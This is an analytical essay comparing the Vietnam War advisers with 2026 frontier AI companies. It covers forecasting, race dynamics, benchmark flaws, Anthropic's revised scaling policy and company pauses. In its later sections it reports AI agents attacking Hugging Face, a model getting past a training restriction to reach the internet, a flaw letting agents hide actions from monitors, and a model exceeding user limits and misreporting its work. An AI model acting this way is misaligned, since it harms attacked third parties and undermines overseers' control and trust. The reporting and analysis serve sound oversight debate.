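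Collins repeats an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so experts had little chance to show what they knew. Collins adds that many of them probably answered without much thought. A newer comparison is also more favorable to specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, and both easily beat educated members of the public.

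A working knowledge of politics therefore seems to help people predict events, but years of specializing add little. This weakens the argument that a few Vietnam specialists would have saved Kennedy and Johnson from their errors. The China hands had been right about Chiang, but remembering only the specialists who were right is the same kind of mistake as counting only failures. Lansdale knew Vietnam well, yet he urged Kennedy to back Diem. Thompson had helped beat the insurgents in Malaya, but his plan did not work in the Mekong Delta.

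But experts do more than predict, and Tetlock himself thinks they are very good at asking useful questions and imagining possible futures. Someone who knew the villages could have asked whether farmers wanted to live behind a fence, which many of the men inspecting the hamlets did not think to ask.

### Sameness of background

A group can be more accurate than its members because their errors partly cancel out, but this works only if the errors differ. If *n* people are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average forecast is

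*√(r + (1 − r)/n)*

times the typical error of one person. With seven advisers and unrelated errors (*r* = 0), the group's error is only 38 percent of an individual's. If the advisers share most of their assumptions and *r* is 0.8, it is 91 percent. Adding more advisers of the same kind would hardly help, since the figure can never fall below 89 percent. These values of *r* are only illustrations, because nobody can measure it for Johnson's advisers.

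Averaging forecasts can cancel errors well, as it did for Tetlock's hedgehogs. Their average forecast beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, because they believed in different big ideas and made mistakes in different directions. The average for foxes beat only about 70 percent of foxes. The superforecasters and specialists of 2022, however, both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have removed either error.

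It is less clear what happens when people talk to each other as well as having their answers averaged. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reported that forecasters in the tournament did better after training in probability and when they worked in teams. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025) reanalyzed data from the tournament and found that these benefits shrank, vanished or reversed after controlling for other differences in how people took part. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked skilled because they waited or picked easy questions. Barbara Mellers, who led the original work, has proposed a joint study with opponents to settle the matter in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. The tournament's best forecasters remain impressive, but it is uncertain how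 much of their success came from talent, teamwork or tactics.

Starting from the same belief seems more dangerous for a team than being friendly, since discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, which analyzed the conversations of forecasting teams, found that cooperative teams were more accurate than uncooperative ones, and that teams did better when they discussed probabilities openly. Janis had warned that the more amiable a policy group was, the less critically it would think, but people who get along can still hold different views.

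A common education was probably not the main reason Johnson's advisers shared the belief that South Vietnam must not fall. Ball moved in the same circles as the others, but he had seen the French fail in Indochina. He also made different mistakes, expecting war with China while most of his colleagues underestimated how long Hanoi would fight. Giving his views more weight might therefore have improved the group's judgment even where he was wrong.

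## AI companies: talent, mission and the belief in a race

Johnson's advisers disagreed about a great deal, but nearly all of them believed that South Vietnam must not fall. A shared belief similarly shapes the decisions of the leaders of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI systems. These leaders expect someone to build AI that surpasses people at almost everything, perhaps within a few years, and they think it matters greatly who does it first. The two leading companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

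### Comparisons with Vietnam

Few writers seem to have compared these companies directly with the men who planned the Vietnam War. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry's Vietnam?* in May 2026, after students had booed graduation speakers for mentioning AI. He wrote that arrogance had kept the war going for years despite evidence that it was failing, at a cost of about a trillion dollars in today's money. He suspected that the trillions now going into AI might be a similar mistake, because the systems were still unreliable and most trial projects had not paid off.

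This comparison is about waste, so it depends on whether AI is useful. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders doubt that the companies will ever make lasting profits, but even they write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) that the companies' products "are doing a lot of good in the world". A comment on Marcus's essay, apparently from a reader, makes a narrower comparison between body counts and scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what a system can do, because both can rise while the real situation gets worse. Nobody in Washington could recount the dead, but outsiders can rerun many of these tests.

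Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. He warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Why people who fear AI build it

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI later that year, wrote to Elon Musk that nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that arguing for safety was not enough, and that it had to be at the leading edge of AI to influence the technology. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several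 other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's main rival.

Amodei set out his reasoning most fully in January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields may be only a year or two away. It could escape human control, help terrorists or let a dictator seize power.
2. The method for building it is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast.
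3. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop.
4. The democracies should therefore deny those countries advanced chips, and use the lead this gives them to build AI more carefully.

In the same essay he called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI improves. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. McNamara kept defending his policy in public after he changed his mind about it, whereas Amodei published his new view while still running his company.

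Amodei calls Anthropic's approach "a middle way" between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. Johnson's officials also presented their choices as a middle course, but they never gave him an equally detailed plan for leaving Vietnam. Amodei has now proposed ways to slow down, though he still rejects a halt as impossible and undesirable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how a careful company is supposed to make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also admits that the method works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

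Anthropic may therefore both reduce the danger by setting an example and increase it by speeding everyone up. Amodei believes the first effect is larger, so the world is safer with his company than without it. He may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and his evidence about recruits comes from a company with an interest in the answer.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is an improvement on McNaughton, who never described a result that would make the United States stop bombing. But Amodei's condition is a change in the company's beliefs, and he does not name a test result that would force one.

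### Markets and true believers

Schneier and Sanders think the companies' structure matters more than their founders' intentions. They note that developers who feared uncontrolled corporate AI founded first OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that each group claimed it could be trusted to serve humanity. In their view, market pressures then came to control each company. By June 2026 both had filed to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over the companies if investors reject them.

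Their best point is that the pace of the business pushes any manager, however well-meaning, to release the next model quickly. A leading model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears, so a company has little time to earn its money back. They offer less evidence that market pressure has determined particular safety decisions. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026), the company filed its public share prospectus in late October, which lets outsiders compare what it tells investors with what it says elsewhere.

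In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport puts more weight on belief than on money. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will "care less about the damage" they do. His example is the Hugging Face attack. He writes that OpenAI gave its agents dangerous abilities and removed restrictions because it wanted to do well on a hacking test that seemed an important step toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He concedes that the planned share sale may also have played a part.

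Newport is also sure that these companies cannot build superintelligence and are many inventions away from it. That confidence is hard to justify when AI is improving so quickly. Amodei wrote in January that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier and was now beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. But Newport's argument about carelessness doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. Johnson's advisers also accepted great harm to protect American credibility, and they would have done so whether or not it was in as much danger as they thought. Newport weakens his case when he calls the companies' staff "far too weird" to act reasonably, since the pressure he describes would also affect ordinary people.

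### The bomb and the missile gap

Some writers on AI risk see a closer warning in two earlier races that gifted people joined because they misjudged a rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard had kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years because he feared its use, but he helped start an American program because he thought Hitler might build a bomb first. In June 1942 the German government decided not to attempt a full-scale bomb program, but the Americans did not know this and went on racing.

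Joseph Rotblat, a Manhattan Project scientist, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned. By Daniel Ellsberg's account, Rotblat was the only one who left for that reason. The other scientists had joined to stop Hitler, but by then they had spent years on the work and were close to success.

Ellsberg took part in the second race, about a decade before he copied the Pentagon Papers. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and launched the first satellite, *Sputnik*. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviets could have several hundred such missiles as early as 1959, and would almost certainly have them by 1961. With that many, they might destroy most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. Politicians called the expected Soviet advantage the "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

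Ellsberg wrote in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), that RAND's analysts were as clever a group as he had ever met. They argued bluntly, worked late into the night and believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there and would gladly have worked without pay. The analysts' studies helped make the case for a rapid missile program.

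In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, while the United States had about forty. The earlier forecasts had been at least fifty times too high. Ellsberg was even more struck that the Soviets could have built far more and had not. They had passed up their only chance of a surprise attack, so they were probably not planning one. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had "unintentionally, yet inexcusably" made the world less safe.

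Secrecy helped the mistake persist. Army and Navy analysts had doubted the high forecasts, but their views had little influence, and the government classified the corrected estimate so highly that few people could read it. The United States kept building missiles after the corrected estimate had removed the original reason for haste.

The scientists and analysts had reason to worry, because Germany had excellent physicists and a Soviet lead in missiles would have been dangerous. Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals, too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than American officials had expected. But the atomic race with Germany and the missile race with the Soviet Union show that ability and good intentions do little to prevent mistakes when everyone in a group relies on the same wrong estimate. Averaging the opinions of RAND's analysts would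 not have corrected a figure that all of them had read in the same secret reports.

### How close are the rivals?

AI companies can observe their rivals better than Ellsberg could observe the Soviets. Anyone can test a model once its maker releases it, and several Chinese companies let people download theirs free. In *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (April 2026), Robert Wright cited an estimate that America led China by seven months. In August, Schneier and Sanders described Chinese and free models as "only a few months behind". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, published in September, Alberto wrote that China was too far behind to threaten the two leading American companies soon. These judgments differ, but none implies an error as large as the missile gap.

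Released models reveal less about what a company is still developing. In late October, according to Mowshowitz, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, that outsiders could not yet use. Released models also reveal little about a government's plans. RAND's analysts were wrong about Soviet intentions as well as the number of Soviet missiles. Similarly, an accurate measure of the gap between American and Chinese models cannot show whether China's leaders are trying to win a race or simply building a profitable industry.

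It is also unclear what winning would mean. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy, engineers and alliances would matter so much less.

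The strongest reason for racing is that the first lead may be permanent. The writer Sebastian Mallaby explains this view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. Once each model can write its successor, the leader may improve so fast that nobody ever catches up. Mallaby thinks people at Anthropic hold this view particularly strongly.

A simple game shows how much depends on it. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for one of two competing companies.

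| This company's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Races, and the first lead is permanent | 4 | 1 |
| Races, and the lead lasts only months | 2 | 1 |

If the first lead is permanent, each company does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both companies race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. If a lead lasts only months, however, a company that expects the other to slow down does better by slowing down too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It still has to race if the other races, so each company needs to know what the other is doing.

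Amodei's first proposal in September was to let outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could tell each company whether the other was slowing down. There is no similar arrangement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead through tighter controls on chips. An offer to cooperate on those terms is hard for China to trust, because it would keep China behind. According to Alberto, China's *Global Times* dismissed the plan as an attempt to keep American control of the technology. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that an earlier warning from Anthropic came days after its reported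 filing for a share sale.

Wright argues that if the American lead grew as AI came close to giving one country complete dominance, China would have more reason to strike first, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. He found that two former Biden officials discussed the latest AI cyber threats on a podcast without mentioning an international agreement, though both wanted a larger American lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" depended on the race. Such a claim makes almost any sacrifice look small, as did Rusk's claim in 1965 that the American commitment was the main pillar of world peace.

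The American companies are partly racing each other, so it is partly their own doing that someone else will build AI anyway. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they could do better than OpenAI. Each new company had a reasonable case for joining the race, but each also gave the others another rival. American officials similarly treated the harm of leaving Vietnam as a given, although their own decisions kept increasing it.

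### Knowledge, money and accountability

The clearest difference between the advisers and the leaders of AI companies is how well they know their field. None of the seven advisers had specialized in Vietnam, and Time faults them for a "steadfast faith in Pentagon models" that reports from the war contradicted. The leaders of AI companies employ many of the people who invented the technology. Amodei has worked on AI since 2014 and helped discover how predictably it improves with more computing power. Even so, he describes training a model as closer to "growing" something than building it and admits that its behavior is hard to predict.

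The argument for racing also requires judgments about China, war and diplomacy, on which AI researchers have no special authority. Amodei did seek advice from people who know more about them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he thanks Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI. But Buchanan is one of the two officials in Wright's account who want a larger American lead, so his advice was unlikely to challenge that part of the argument. A company that recruits through its mission has a similar problem with its staff, because people who think nobody should build such AI are less likely to apply, however able they are.

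Money plays a much larger part in AI than it did in Vietnam. The advisers earned government salaries, and McNamara gave up a far better income at Ford. AI companies' founders and many of their employees own shares, and Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI. Amodei calls the money "the trap", because it makes even simple restraints hard to pass. Every new data center and share sale raises the cost of a slowdown. Companies get faster feedback from the market than Johnson's officials had, since customers can leave and investors can sell. But this feedback mostly comes from failures that customers notice, and a small chance of a disaster for everyone else may not affect sales until it is too late.

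Johnson had to answer to voters and Congress, though he misled both, whereas nobody elected the heads of the AI companies. Ferguson (2026) overstated the case a little in June by arguing, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, that only money and physics limited either the race between the companies or the race between the United States and China. New York and California have passed safety laws, though Amodei notes that they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal government can also act abruptly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, without explaining the security concern.

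State lawmakers want stronger rules. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". But according to Alberto, President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

By November Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. They should be able to see more of the company than Congress could of the war in 1965, and they do not depend on its managers for promotion, whereas officers in Saigon depended on their superiors. But their job is to check and report. The CIA's analysts reported accurately on Vietnam, and Johnson could ignore them because they had no power to stop anything.

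The war mainly harmed Vietnamese villagers and young soldiers, while the advisers risked little more than their reputations. Some of the harm from AI would also fall on outsiders, such as workers who lose their jobs and organizations that runaway agents attack. But in the worst case that the companies describe, their leaders and their leaders' families would suffer with everyone else. This gives the leaders a stronger personal reason for caution than McNamara had, though it may not be enough. Ellsberg and Alain Enthoven turned down RAND's generous pension plan in the late 1950s because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. But they believed in the missile gap, so their fear of nuclear war made them want to build missiles faster.

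## AI companies: test results, internal warnings and pauses

Fear of disaster restrains a company only if its managers recognize danger in time and act on what they learn. Johnson's officials often had accurate evidence and carried on anyway. In 2026, the AI companies had to decide how to respond to a popular test that no longer worked, employees who thought development was moving too fast, and AI agents that got past their controls.

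### What a coding score measures

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can repair software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the test consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, then writes its own repair. The repair must pass two sets of checks that the model cannot see. Those in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while those in the second check whether the repair has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every check.

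OpenAI released the test in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and thrown out the bad ones. AI companies soon used it routinely to advertise new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some checks required details that the description left out. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other checks tested for fixes the description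 didn't mention, such as repairs to three separate faults when it mentioned only one.

The auditors also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The programmers' original repairs are on public websites, and AI companies train their models on text from such sites. OpenAI used one model to question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For at least some of the problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem. Google's model did so given only a problem's identification code, and got the line numbers right.

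Bad checks make a model look worse than it is, and leaked answers make it look better. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the test, were flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time. Further gains would have to come largely from the flawed problems, which are much easier for a model that had the answers in its training data. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

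Code can also pass valid checks and still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed repairs that had passed the automatic checks and would have rejected many of them. The maintainers covered only three of the twelve projects, but their judgment is closer than the score to what an employer wants to know.

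OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to do the same. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the test's problems were bad, now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI responded better than the Army, whose officers kept reporting body counts that many of them thought were inflated. But OpenAI lost little by giving up the test, because the scores had almost stopped rising and no longer distinguished the best models well.

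### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that every such test will eventually fail in a similar way. It starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be measured begin to work toward the measure and neglect its purpose. AI companies compete on public tests, so they have a strong reason to train their models to do well on them.

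Gasser and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of deliberate cheating. Its engineers wrote software that recognized official emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser and colleagues also warn that AI models, some of which can recognize tests, may learn to behave differently during them without anyone intending it. They exaggerate when they write that models adapt "while they are being evaluated". Companies change models mostly by training them between tests, so managers can still choose not to train toward a score.

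Gasser and colleagues also describe how the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. Technicians had tested the mirror before launch, but their instrument was faulty, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Gasser and colleagues therefore want AI tests to expire unless someone shows they still work. They also want several evaluators with different interests to keep comparing test results with what happens when people use the models.

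A misleading coding score may do little harm, but misleading results are more dangerous when a company uses tests to decide whether a model is safe to build or release, as Anthropic had promised to do.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to test results. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before it went further. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe.

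Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **The tests were unclear.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
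- **Governments had done less than it hoped.** Anthropic had expected that reaching a danger level would help persuade other companies and governments to act.
- **The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company.** RAND had judged that the highest level of protection against theft by foreign governments was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if a careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to delay only in certain conditions, most of which involve "highly capable" models. The policy defines these as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

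| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model. | It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. |
| All rivals at that level have strong safeguards. | It will match or exceed them, and will delay if it has to. |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. | It will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay. |
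| A close rival has weak safeguards. | It makes no promise to delay. |

Anthropic's policy does not list the last case, although it resembles the one the company gave as its reason for the change. A company in a tight race with a careless rival is also under the most pressure to cut corners.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. Bank officers who refused to lower a failing borrower's rating had a similar motive. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and concluded that it was better for the company to be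 honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have attracted much more scrutiny than a report that admits high risk and defends going ahead. The new policy requires regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, but Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress. It requires outside review of the risk reports only under narrow conditions.

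The timing also supports the critics. Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. If one had, the old policy required the company to explain how it had dealt with the main risks of a model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on those risks for its newest model, but the change removed a requirement it might soon have had to meet.

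Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on the forum LessWrong in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a company has not really committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large revisions, and that his earlier writing had described such pledges as a route to regulation and allowed for escape clauses. Another commenter complained that few people had mentioned how much Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain from Anthropic's sale of shares.

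Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives more broadly. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its products could already do. She thought it was dropping a "veneer of safety". CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) notes that the change came the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its AI, though Anthropic has published nothing that connects the two.

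Anthropic had written the kind of stopping rule that McNamara later wished there had been for the Vietnam War, and withdrew it before it could require the company to stop. But it announced and explained the change the same day, whereas Bundy had wanted little public notice of the decision to bomb.

### Employees who object

In July 2026, employees of AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei called for a slowdown under almost the same title. The similarity suggests that the employees' argument had reached the leadership of at least one company, but Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind.

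Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety. A leading researcher still at the company then said there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during the autumn. Some argued that the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

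On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to the crowd. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

These critics were much more public than most of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War. George Ball resigned in 1966 without attacking Johnson's policy, and Ellsberg faced criminal charges for releasing the Pentagon Papers. AI researchers can usually find other work in their field, so they have less reason to keep quiet to protect their careers. But each resignation leaves one fewer doubter inside the company.

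Anthropic has some formal protections for employees who stay. Under its 2026 policy, staff can report possible violations anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the official in charge of the policy. The board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. The company promises protection from retaliation to anyone who makes a report, and promises not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March it also announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something broke the rules.

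These protections would have helped an analyst in 1967 who wanted to report falsified enemy strength figures more than they would have helped Ball, who thought the policy itself was wrong. An Anthropic employee who believes the next model is too dangerous has no violation to report if the company's policy allows it to build the model. The employee can speak publicly, but the same managers still decide whether to build it.

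### OpenAI's pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, and outside investigators reported on the July attack on Hugging Face within weeks. OpenAI paused again in September. On September 20, one of its research models got around a restriction during training and reached the internet. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That is quick for an organization, but software that can act many times a second can do a lot in that time.

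OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network security and improved its ability to shut models down. It resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, and said its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected.

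The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had reviewed OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

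At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

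OpenAI's test result changed a decision within weeks, which Enthoven's figures on attrition never did. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since businesses do not want to buy an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The hardest case would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI kept refining the underlying model, which may help shape later versions.

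### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

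The delay of at least six weeks was significant by the industry's standards. Amodei estimated that the leading American companies were often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models were generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. In February Anthropic had argued that if a careful company stopped alone, it could make the world less safe. It now chose a short delay without waiting for its rivals, which its policy permitted but did not require.

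Reports differ on how much Anthropic paused. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes both the training delay and a halt to the general release of new advanced models, but adds that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months. The training delay is easier to check because it has a start date and a minimum length.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This is weak evidence against the fear that investors will punish any company that slows down. But rumors had also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which it had not confirmed, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

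Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would start with 14 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing, but thinks that even its best practices are far from adequate. He also thinks Anthropic draws other companies into racing toward superintelligence as well as toward better safeguards.

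### Compared with 1965 to 1968

AI companies can learn of some failures much faster than Johnson's advisers could. The scientists who studied Rolling Thunder for McNamara reported about eighteen months after the bombing began, and Johnson widened it anyway. OpenAI detected, investigated and repaired a fault in less than two weeks.

But this speed applies only to failures the monitors detect. When a question takes longer to answer, the companies may be worse off than McNamara was. Rolling Thunder was still much the same campaign when the scientists finished studying it. Anthropic's laboratory study of biological risk took so long that newer models had surpassed the ones it tested.

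The public also learns more now. OpenAI disclosed the September incident after five days, while CIA director Richard Helms's secret 1967 paper on the limited risks of defeat stayed hidden for decades, even from McNamara. But companies still choose when to publish much of this information. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier.

AI companies can also stop more easily than the Johnson administration could. McNaughton could find no "circuit breaker" for ground troops, but a company can halt a training run without admitting defeat, abandoning an ally or leaving soldiers in danger. Johnson could stop the bombing, though his pause in May 1965 seems mainly to have cleared the way for heavier attacks. OpenAI used its pause to repair faults, but it was also preparing to continue.

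In all these cases, the companies decided when to stop and when to start again. METR and Redwood could report what they found but could not keep OpenAI from resuming. Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. Under such a law, a company could no longer remove its obligation to stop by rewriting its policy.
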